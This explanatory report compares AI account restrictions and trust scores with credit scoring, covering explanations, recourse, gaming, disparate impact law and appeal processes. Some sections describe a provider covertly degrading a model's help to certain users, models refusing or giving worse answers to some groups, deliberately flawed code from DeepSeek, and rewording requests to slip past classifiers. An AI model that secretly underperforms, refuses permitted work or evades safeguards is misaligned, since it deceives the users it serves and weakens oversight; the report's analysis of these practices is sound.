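
### Whether explanations help people spot errors

The best evidence on the more detailed levels comes from lending. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an online experiment with 8,860 British adults. Each participant saw five made-up credit card applications, each with the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had helped to make it. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for every correct answer.

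The algorithm had correctly accepted one applicant and correctly rejected another, who had four debts in collection and was using 96% of the credit limit. It had wrongly rejected the other three. In one case, the lender's data included a debt collection that didn't appear in the applicant's profile. In another, the algorithm considered only debt collections and ignored a £180,000 income. In the third, it left out important information, including a £280,000 income.

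The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, next to the average for past applicants. Another saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt the applicant. A third saw the same information as the second, plus the averages. The last group also saw the exact rule. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule for the successful applicant amounted to accepting anyone with no debt collections and no late payments in the past two years.

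The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly, to within about a percentage point:

| Decision | All the data | Factors used | Factors and averages | Factors, averages and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
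| Ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Overall | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

Seeing how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at noticing wrong data but much worse at noticing a bad rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. Seeing how the algorithm worked also made people more confident. About 72% of those who saw all the data felt able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% of the other groups.

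Suppose OpenAI tells Ruth that the limit is ten flagged requests and she sent 14. She might count them, get 14 and conclude that the restriction is correct, when the mistake is that the rule doesn't account for permission. If OpenAI instead listed everything it had considered, she might notice that her client's letter was missing. The effect would probably be weaker for Ruth than for the participants, because she already knows she has permission and has more at stake than someone judging a stranger's application.

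The experiment doesn't show whether giving reasons is better than giving none, because every group got some explanation. It also rewarded challenging rejections, since three of the four were wrong. A participant who challenged all four would have scored 80%, nearly as much as the best group. If most of a provider's restrictions were correct, an explanation that made people readier to accept them would do less harm. Still, over 90% of participants accepted the correct rejection, so they weren't challenging blindly.

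### What people say they want

In late 2024, the research organisation NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK adults about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), which reports the results, found that 62% thought an explanation should always accompany an automated decision, while only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. The 62% seems to include people who would rather have humans make the decisions and explain them, a group that the institute puts at 37% and NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* puts at 31%. On either figure, many of the people who want explanations would also prefer a human to make the decision.

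Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, found that 98.4% of their respondents thought a customer refused a loan was entitled to an explanation. But the survey had only 62 participants, recruited through emails or social media posts. Respondents most often wanted an explanation to include a full list of the criteria (83.3%), followed by the bank's concerns about the application (81.7%). One respondent suggested adding advice on how to get approved next time.

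These surveys are decent evidence that people want reasons, but they don't reliably show which reasons would help them. In the FCA experiment, people who saw the exact rule were the most likely to say they had enough information, but they also made the most mistakes.

### Counterfactuals and recourse

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without the company having to reveal how its model works.

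To find a counterfactual, the company searches for the smallest change to a person's record that would turn the refusal into approval. In simplified form, it looks for the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = "allow". Here x is the actual record, x′ is an altered version, f is the model's decision and d measures how far apart the two records are. Ruth's record, for example, might contain 14 exploit requests and no letter from her client. One counterfactual reduces the requests to seven, and another adds the letter.

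*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) uses "recourse" to mean a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things they control. Ruth, for example, can upload a letter this afternoon, but she can't change how many requests she sent last week. For models that add up weighted factors, the paper presents a method that finds the easiest set of changes that would work or proves that none exists. It also shows that ordinary modelling choices can affect whether people have recourse.

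So a provider can give someone accurate reasons and no recourse. If Anthropic turned down Ruth's firm because of the country it operates in, she would know why but have nothing to fix. Knowing the reason would at least save her from reapplying every seven days.

The smallest change to an application's numbers may not be the easiest to make. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the factors in a model don't correspond neatly to actions people can take. Adding a second certified tester changes one number in Ruth's application, but she would have to hire someone. The provider might also change its rule before she had finished, so such advice is much more useful if the provider promises to honour it for, say, 60 days.

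### When a disclosed reason helps attackers

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes scoring as a game in which the scorer publishes a rule and people then decide whether to change their features to satisfy it. They make the change when the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils from homes with more books tend to do better. If it admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill their attics with unread books.

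Suppose access to a less restricted model is worth 5 to every user, and the provider favours users who say their purpose is defensive. Typing that claim takes effort worth 0.1, so once the provider discloses the rule, testers and attackers each gain 4.9 by typing it.

Claiming a defensive purpose may have been informative while the rule was secret. Suppose that, in the earlier pool of 950 legitimate testers and 50 attackers, 60% of the testers and 20% of the attackers would make the claim unprompted. Then 570 testers and 10 attackers would make it, so only 1.7% of the people making it would be attackers. After disclosure, everyone makes the claim, and that share rises to 5%, the same as in the whole pool. Secrecy does protect this signal, although attackers could easily guess the rule.

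Now suppose the provider asks for proof of an employer instead, and supplying it takes 1 off an honest employee's payoff and 10 off an impostor's. The employee would still gain 4 overall, but the impostor would lose 5, so only the employee sends proof. The provider can safely disclose this rule, and keeping it secret would leave the provider worse off because honest users wouldn't know what to send.

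In general, disclosure is safe when access is worth more than the change costs an honest user and less than it costs an attacker. If access were worth 50 to a well-funded criminal group, the group would pay the 10 and still gain 40, so the provider would need to require stronger proof for its most dangerous capabilities. The cost also varies among honest users. Ruth has no employer, and setting up a firm might cost her more than 5. The provider could include her by also accepting her client's confirmed permission, which she could get with an email but an impostor would find much harder to get.

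This suggests a distinction within the fourth level of disclosure. A refused user might be told that half as many requests would have been fine, which is the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. An attacker can easily use that information, because he can slow down with little trouble. Telling users which proof would lift the restriction reveals much less to attackers and is also more useful to Ruth.

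A provider can also respond to gaming by raising its threshold. Suppose it wants to admit people whose true score is above 10, faking each extra point costs $1, and access is worth $5. People with true scores between 5 and 10 will then fake their way to 10. The provider could require 15, which only people with true scores above 10 will find worth reaching. But a user with a true score of 12, who should be admitted, now has to fake three points to get in. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that raising the threshold to counter gaming puts a greater burden on people who deserved to be accepted.

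### What borrowers did with public credit factors

For years, FICO did not tell borrowers how its scores worked, but in 2000 it began publishing the main factors. Lui and colleagues give the weights as 35% for repayment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and mix of credit types.

Most credit scoring factors are fairly safe to publish, because the easiest way to look like someone who pays on time is usually to pay on time. A borrower who learns the factors and starts paying her bills improves her score and also becomes a better risk. The equivalent for AI would be a user who learns that sharing her password set off a security alert and stops sharing it.

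The length of a credit history was easier to fake. A cardholder can add someone else as an authorised user, and the card's history may then appear in that person's file. Parents and spouses do this for ordinary reasons. In the 2000s, companies began selling places on strangers' accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. Buyers might pay hundreds of dollars, but a better mortgage rate could save them far more.

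Brevoort, Avery and Canner (2013), in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, estimated that piggybacking could raise scores substantially, especially for people with short credit histories or few accounts. This is some evidence against Citron and Pasquale's view that gaming doesn't matter much because credit signals are hard to fake.

FICO announced in 2007 that its next scoring model would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would also have hurt people who had built a credit history on a spouse's card, and Regulation B generally requires lenders to consider that history. In 2008 FICO reversed the decision, saying it had found a way to reduce the benefit of bought accounts while still counting the others.

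So publishing the factors probably helped some people cheat, although credit repair companies could also have found this weakness by trial and error. Lenders still rely on the scores. FICO could take several years to correct the problem because the harm was a somewhat larger number of bad loans, but an AI provider worried about a single serious attack has less time.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

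In June 2026 Anthropic hid a restriction from the users it affected. The restriction depended on the content of requests rather than on a trust score, but much the same arguments about secrecy apply.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of its most capable model, on 9 June. If the model's classifiers detected a risky cybersecurity or biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The 319-page system card also described a safeguard that showed users no notice and that applied to work on developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the infrastructure to train a model across many computers.

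Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make it less effective. Anthropic could modify the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it wrote, or use a slightly retrained version. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

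Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for the restriction. The company was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Neither reason explains why users shouldn't be told about the restriction. An engineer who asked why her training run kept failing could have received a plausible but weak answer, spent days on it, and blamed herself or the model.

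The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to be underhandedly denied access for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

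Some critics would have accepted a visible restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. A blog review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic could legitimately stop competitors from using the model to build their own, but considered hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

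Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal, but the restriction stayed. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also defended the restriction on national security grounds, saying it was meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

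In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defends the secrecy. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote. The company argued that making them robust takes time, whereas it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives.

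This argument is serious because someone who can see each refusal can keep rewording a request until one gets through. To prevent that, the provider has to refuse some harmless requests that are close to the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a "safety margin" in the company's cybersecurity classifiers, which it deliberately set to block requests it knew were probably benign. According to Goldman, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers, but didn't say how many more.

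But a hidden mistake usually does more damage than a visible one. Suppose a hidden false refusal wastes ten hours of an engineer's time because she trusts a bad answer, while a visible one wastes ten minutes because she has to try another model. The visible safeguard is better for legitimate users unless it makes more than 60 times as many mistakes. The hidden one also gives the people behind the other 99.97% of traffic a reason to doubt their answers, because they can't tell that Anthropic has left them alone.

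Later changes to Fable 5 suggest that a provider can narrow a visible safeguard over time. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. But the cybersecurity safeguards had become stricter in late June, when Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a workaround that Amazon researchers had found, and the classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. Both changes concern safeguards that were visible from the start, so we can't use either to estimate how many extra false refusals the move from hidden to visible safeguards caused.

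Secrecy may also have worked least well against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A well-funded competitor would test the code it received and could compare Fable 5 with other models, while a lone researcher would probably take longer to notice a problem.

Anthropic now tells users about each switch without publishing exactly what triggers its classifiers. OpenAI could do the same when its flag on Ruth's account causes GPT-6 Astra to refuse a request. A flagged attacker might respond by opening a new account, but OpenAI could make that harder by requiring an identity check before a new account can do advanced security work. The check would take Ruth a few minutes, while a banned attacker would need a new identity to pass it.

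## Whether scores refuse some groups more than others

A provider that wrongly refuses 1% of its legitimate users might refuse every group at about that rate, or it might rarely refuse native English speakers and refuse everyone else fairly often. The overall rate would be 1% in either case.

Disparate impact is the legal term for what happens when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. If OpenAI restricted Ruth because she is a woman, that would be disparate treatment. If it restricted everyone who logged in from several countries in a week, and most of those people were immigrants, that could be disparate impact even though nobody at OpenAI intended to target immigrants.

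### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The Supreme Court first accepted such a claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), against a power company whose job criteria kept out a disproportionate number of Black applicants and had little to do with job performance. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) sets out how courts now decide these cases. Suppose a provider restricts security work on any account that connects through a VPN, which hides the user's location, and a group of immigrants sues under a law that covers the provider:

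1. The immigrants must identify the specific rule and show that it causes a substantial difference between groups. A statistical gap isn't enough, because immigrants might be losing access for some other reason.
2. The provider must then justify the rule, for example by showing that attackers use VPNs much more often than other customers do.
3. The immigrants can still win by proving that a less discriminatory rule would meet the provider's need. Letting VPN users keep their access if they log in with a security key might be one.

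For the first step, US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule. They generally look for a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group. This works badly for trust scores. Take two groups of 10,000 legitimate users:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Accepted | 98% | 90% |

Group B's acceptance rate of 90% is 0.92 times group A's 98%, well above the 0.8 needed to pass the test. Yet the provider wrongly refuses people in group B five times as often as people in group A. It would fail the test only if group B's false refusal rate rose above 21.6%, nearly 11 times group A's 2%.

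Employers reject most applicants, while AI providers accept nearly everyone, so the ratio of acceptance rates between groups stays close to 1 almost whatever the provider does. Comparing refusal rates avoids this problem but can exaggerate a gap, since 0.01% and 0.05% also differ by a factor of five. A provider should publish both rates and the number of people behind them. The employment guidelines still let regulators act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and the gap in the table is more than 20 times its standard error.

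Supporters of disparate impact law say it catches hidden motives and helps undo past discrimination. Critics say it burdens decision-makers who can't tell in advance which rules will have unequal effects, and tempts them to discriminate to make the numbers match. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after the city of New Haven threw out its fire department's promotion exams because of the results for Black and Hispanic candidates. A mostly white group of firefighters who had passed sued and won in the Supreme Court. An AI provider could equalise the rates in the table just by wrongly refusing another 800 people in group A, which would help nobody.

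### The CFPB's change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended this "effects test" to apply to lending under ECOA. The official commentary added that people could use it to challenge neutral factors in a credit scoring system. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued on 22 April, removed the test, and the regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for it. The agency had proposed the change in November 2025 and adopted it unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments.

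The CFPB argues that ECOA's text never mentions effects, unlike other statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on them, and that the old rule relied on congressional committee reports. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that the Court read similar language broadly in *Griggs*. Congress also amended the Act several times without objecting to the effects test. The 1976 Senate report is quite strong evidence of what Congress wanted, because it names *Griggs* as a guide. But judges may not let a committee report settle the meaning of a statute, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows claims based on effects.

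A lender still breaks the law if it picks a neutral factor, such as a postcode, as a deliberate stand-in for race. But the applicant now has to prove the lender's intent, which would be very hard if a model weighs hundreds of factors that nobody chose individually.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first in Washington in May. The Alliance's co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test their models for disparities and could lose business under the new rule. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued, so it took effect on 21 July (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The two sides are due to finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the case will probably reach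 the Supreme Court, where the CFPB may well win. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to an NCLC press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

People refused a mortgage can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted them in 2015. The housing department, HUD, put its own version of the test into a regulation in 2013 and proposed repealing it this January (Federal Register, 2026), but a repeal wouldn't overturn the Court's decision. Some states also allow these claims for car loans and credit cards. Federal agencies are less likely to help. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

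NCLC notes that the adverse action rules are still in force, so if the lender refuses Ruth, it must tell her why. She would find it harder to do anything about a reason that is true but counts against women more than men.

ECOA never covered AI subscriptions, so the change doesn't directly remove any protection from refused AI users. The Americans with Disabilities Act may help some of them more, because it bars businesses open to the public from using criteria that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people. A blind user who can't line up a live selfie could try to rely on it, although courts disagree about whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online.

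### Average scores, accuracy and outcomes

Research on credit and race often gets muddled because people use the answer to one question as the answer to another. It helps to set the questions beside what a researcher would measure at an AI provider:

| Question | Measure in lending | Measure at an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Do average scores differ? | Mean credit score by group | Flags per account by group |
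| Do the scores predict equally well? | Defaults among people with the same score | Share of flagged accounts that were really misusing the model |
| Do outcomes differ for people of equal risk? | Refusals and interest rates | Delays, refusals and bans |

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) covers all three. Credit files contain dates of birth but not race or sex, and federal law generally stops lenders from asking about either, except on mortgage applications. The Board's staff therefore combined 301,536 anonymous TransUnion records with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. They had each person's record from June 2003 and December 2004, so they could see who had fallen behind on payments in between.

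On average, Black and Hispanic people scored substantially lower than white and Asian people, and people under 30 scored substantially lower than older people. Accounting for estimated income, neighbourhood and other characteristics narrowed the gaps but didn't always close them. The Board had no data on wealth, education or employment, so it couldn't fully explain the gaps that remained.

A gap in average scores could mean that some factor in the score stands in for race. To check, the Board built its own scoring model and then rebuilt it using people of only one race. A factor that predicted repayment only by standing in for race should lose its weight in the second version. The scores hardly changed. When the staff did the same with age, the scores of younger people and recent immigrants fell and those of older people rose. They traced this to the length of a person's credit history, which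 partly stood in for age but also predicted repayment in its own right.

In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2012) matched credit bureau records to demographic data and also found no evidence of disparate impact by race, ethnicity or sex, and limited evidence of it by age. They define disparate impact more narrowly than the courts do, counting it only when a factor predicts repayment solely because it reveals which group someone belongs to. A court could still find a disparate impact where a factor predicts repayment well within every group, if it substantially lowers one group's scores and the lender has a fairer alternative.

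An AI provider could use the same method. If its detector treats broken English as a sign of misuse, the provider could refit the detector on data only from people who write that way and check whether the other factors keep their weights.

### Accuracy and thin files

People with higher scores had fewer serious late payments in every group the Federal Reserve Board examined, but the risk at a given score differed between groups. Black borrowers fell behind more often, on average, than other people with similar scores. Asian borrowers, married people and recent immigrants did better than their scores predicted. The immigrants had short credit histories in the United States, so their files looked like those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably. An experienced tester who opened a Claude account last week has much the same problem, since her record may look like that of an attacker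 with a new account.

A score can also be right about a group on average but poor at telling its members apart. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically underserved groups, by roughly 5% for minority borrowers and 10% for people in the lowest fifth of incomes. Most of the problem arose because these borrowers more often had thin files, with too little credit history to support a reliable score, so changing the scoring formula wouldn't have helped much.

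Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants default, and it approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 5%. Two applicants are equally careful. The first has a clean ten-year record, which cuts the odds of default to a quarter and gives her an estimated risk of 2.7%. The second has a clean record of only one year, which halves the odds and gives her an estimated risk of 5.3%, so the lender refuses her even though it has seen nothing bad in her record.

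Blattner and Nelson then used a model of the US mortgage market to estimate the effect of making scores equally precise for everyone. The gap in approval rates for disadvantaged groups shrank by about half. This result comes from a simulation and leaves the other half of the gap unexplained, but it suggests that better records could narrow the gap considerably.

Far fewer American adults lack a credit record than researchers once thought. The CFPB estimated in 2015 that 26 million had no record in 2010. In a technical correction in 2025, it cut that figure to about 13.5 million and put the number for 2020 at about 7 million. Another 25 million or so had a record that was not enough to produce a score, so most people without a score do have a credit record.

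A thin file hurts a new AI user if the provider requires positive evidence before it grants access, but not if it restricts only accounts with many flags. ChatGPT's age prediction applies teen protections when it lacks information, and the verified access programmes don't admit people who can't provide the required proof. Both will be hardest on people with little history or few documents, however trustworthy they are.

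### What borrowers of equal risk pay

The Federal Reserve Board found that Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with the same credit scores. Since the same score didn't mean the same risk, the difference in interest could reflect discrimination, factors the Board couldn't measure, or both.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found a way around that problem. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take over the risk of default on many US mortgages for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The risk of default then gives the lender no reason to charge one borrower more than another in the same category. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher rates, both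 on these loans and on government-insured ones. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that this cost them over $450 million a year. Online lenders that relied on algorithms had similar gaps on the Fannie and Freddie loans and smaller gaps on some of the insured loans.

Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, question whether the higher rates show discrimination. They studied government-insured loans and included discount points, which a borrower pays upfront for a lower rate. Minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. This is a serious objection for the insured loans, and it also shows the risk of measuring only one outcome. An AI provider that compared only bans between groups could miss a difference in delays.

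A more accurate score may not make outcomes more equal. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on millions of US mortgages to compare how well a traditional statistical model and a machine learning model predicted default. The machine learning model predicted better overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from it. In a simulated market, it slightly narrowed the gap between groups in who got a loan but widened the gap in interest rates. A provider could therefore truthfully announce that a new detector has halved its false refusals even if one group sees almost no improvement.

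### How models treat users who state their identity

No comparable research exists on AI trust scores. The closest experiments test how a model answers when it learns something about the user, usually from a short biography at the start of the conversation. They measure the model's behaviour, not how often a provider's account checks flag real people.

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 made-up user biographies followed by requests it might refuse. The model was more likely to refuse younger, female and Asian-American users who asked for censored or illegal information. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions the user would probably dislike. Even naming a favourite American football team changed the refusal rate, apparently because the model inferred the fan's politics from the team.

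Many of the requests in that experiment were at least questionable, but *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used ordinary test questions about science and common misconceptions, which a model has little reason to refuse. It varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions from less educated users who weren't native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Although the refusal rate roughly tripled, the acceptance rates of 89% and 96.4% give a ratio of 0.92, which would also pass the four-fifths rule.

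Users may reveal their background through how they write, without stating it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports how models judged writers when the same content was written in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched the African American English writers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical criminal cases. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of a user's race, sex and age in their writing affected models' answers about medicine, law and pay.

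A worse answer can be harder to notice than a refusal. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for code and varied who it was for. The model refused about 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. About 19% of its code normally had security flaws, but the figure rose to about 27% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A programmer who received the flawed code would probably have blamed the model's ability, as would any engineers who ran into Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

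OpenAI's own results are more reassuring. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to users whose names suggested different sexes and races. They found no difference in overall quality, and harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases. The studies don't really conflict, because a first name is a much weaker signal than a biography saying that the user left school early and speaks little English.

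These experiments show that a model can treat people differently because of irrelevant facts about them. Their percentages are out of date, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But the subject has become more relevant to account-level restrictions, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to answer according to who is asking, refusing more dual-use requests from flagged users. Someone should check that the model responds only to the flag, and not also to irrelevant details such as a user's spelling.

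### Who can meet the entry conditions

Verified access programmes are meant to spare legitimate users from false refusals, but they help only people who can qualify. Each condition for joining is easier for some people to meet than for others.

The World Bank estimates that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. People who have an ID may still need to pass a face match. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,991 people. Two worked equally well for every group. One of the others wrongly rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often. One of the fair products had a false rejection rate of about 10.5%, so a provider could treat every group alike and still turn away about one in ten honest applicants on the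 first attempt. The study doesn't show how well Persona, the firm OpenAI and Anthropic use, performs.

A wrongly rejected user can usually try again, and more easily with a good camera. A hardware key costs tens of dollars, which is much harder for a student in Lagos to afford than for a consultant in Vienna. OpenAI also requires a second secure way to sign in, and warns that people who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may never get their account back. A careful applicant would therefore buy two keys. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Organisations go through separate onboarding.

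Whatever evidence applicants offer, OpenAI can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, and neither company admits individuals above its lowest tier. Subscribers on cheaper plans may also pay more for what that tier includes. Under the October rules of Anthropic's programme, people on the Pro plan had to buy extra usage credits to use the model Mythos 5.1, while the more expensive Max plan included some use of it.

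None of these conditions refers to race or nationality, and each may look harmless alone. Suppose a programme has five conditions, and 95% of group A but only 90% of group B meet each one. For any single condition the ratio is 0.95, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the conditions are independent, 77% of group A and 59% of group B meet all five, and the ratio falls to 0.76, which fails. An auditor should therefore compare the groups' overall rates of access before looking for the condition responsible.

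Most of these requirements have a decent justification. A hardware key, for example, protects a powerful account from thieves. Shutting Ruth out of the higher tier entirely seems much less necessary. Accepting her client's confirmed permission would probably satisfy the third step of the disparate impact test, because it would let in more people while the provider still learned at least as much about their purpose.

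### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls that briefly required Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. The order took effect at once, and because the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it suspended both models for everyone.

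The order singled out people by nationality, which is disparate treatment, though a company can hardly be blamed for obeying it. Anthropic complied by removing the same access from every customer. A comparison between groups would therefore have found no difference, even though the company was refusing all its American users for no reason that applied to them.

Better verification would have restored access for some of those Americans, but not for the foreign nationals. It would also have created new disparities among the Americans, because an ordinary US driving licence doesn't prove citizenship and only about half of Americans have a passport. If Anthropic had asked for a passport, customers who already had one would have been back at work within minutes, while others waited weeks to get one.

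The order followed a report on the Amazon researchers' workaround, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several less capable models and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, shutting out foreign nationals prevented very little, because they could have used those models instead. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

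### Measuring restrictions by group

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a breakdown of its restrictions by group. Anthropic's half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans are totals, so nobody outside the company can tell whether, say, Nigerian users lose their accounts more often than Canadian ones, or win fewer appeals.

Providers know a customer's country, the language they write in, whether the account belongs to a person or an organisation, and what plan it is on. They could publish false refusal rates for those groups now. They can fairly say that they don't know their customers' race, and most of us wouldn't want them to ask everyone. For race or disability, they could survey a sample of volunteers and let an outside researcher match the answers to refusal records, as the Federal Reserve did with the Social Security Administration's records.

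An auditor could also test a provider without its data by opening matched accounts that do the same authorised security work and differ only in language or country. The auditor would need about 135 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the earlier table (2% against 10%), and about 2,300 in each to have the same chance of detecting a gap between 1% and 2%. A regulator could afford this, but the provider would have to agree not to ban the auditor for running thousands of fake accounts.

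## Whether a refusal can be reviewed while the score stays secret

OpenAI may have good reason not to tell Ruth exactly which requests got her account flagged. It could still show her whole record to someone else and let that person decide whether the restriction was right. Governments and companies have tried several versions of this, which differ in who reviews the case, what the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer can reverse the decision, and how long the review takes.

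### The No Fly List

The US No Fly List bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. It is part of a larger terrorist watchlist that an FBI-run centre maintains. To list someone, the centre needs only "reasonable suspicion" that they pose a terrorist threat.

Until 2015, a traveller who complained to the Department of Homeland Security after an airline turned him away got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the No Fly List. Before the letter went out, the Terrorist Screening Center, which kept the list, checked any entry for him with the agency that had proposed it. If he went to court, the government showed its evidence to the judge but not to him.

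Thirteen people challenged the No Fly List's redress process in *Latif v. Holder*, which the federal district court in Oregon decided in 2014. One of them, Ayman Latif, a Marine veteran stuck in Egypt, had lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't fly home for the required evaluations. The judge called the process "wholly ineffective" and held that it violated due process. She thought simple factual errors could easily put someone on the list, because reasonable suspicion is such a low standard, and that people who didn't know the accusation couldn't explain the error, even when the explanation was easy. She suggested giving people an unclassified summary of the reasons, or showing the classified reasons to a lawyer with security clearance. But she accepted that the government might sometimes have to withhold the reasons entirely.

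The judge also discussed KindHearts, a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. KindHearts had seen only part of the case against it, so it responded as best it could by sending the Treasury 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury later misplaced.

Under the 2015 procedure, if the government has kept US travellers off a flight, it tells them whether they are on the No Fly List. If they ask for more, it names the criterion they met and may summarise the evidence. They can reply, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review.

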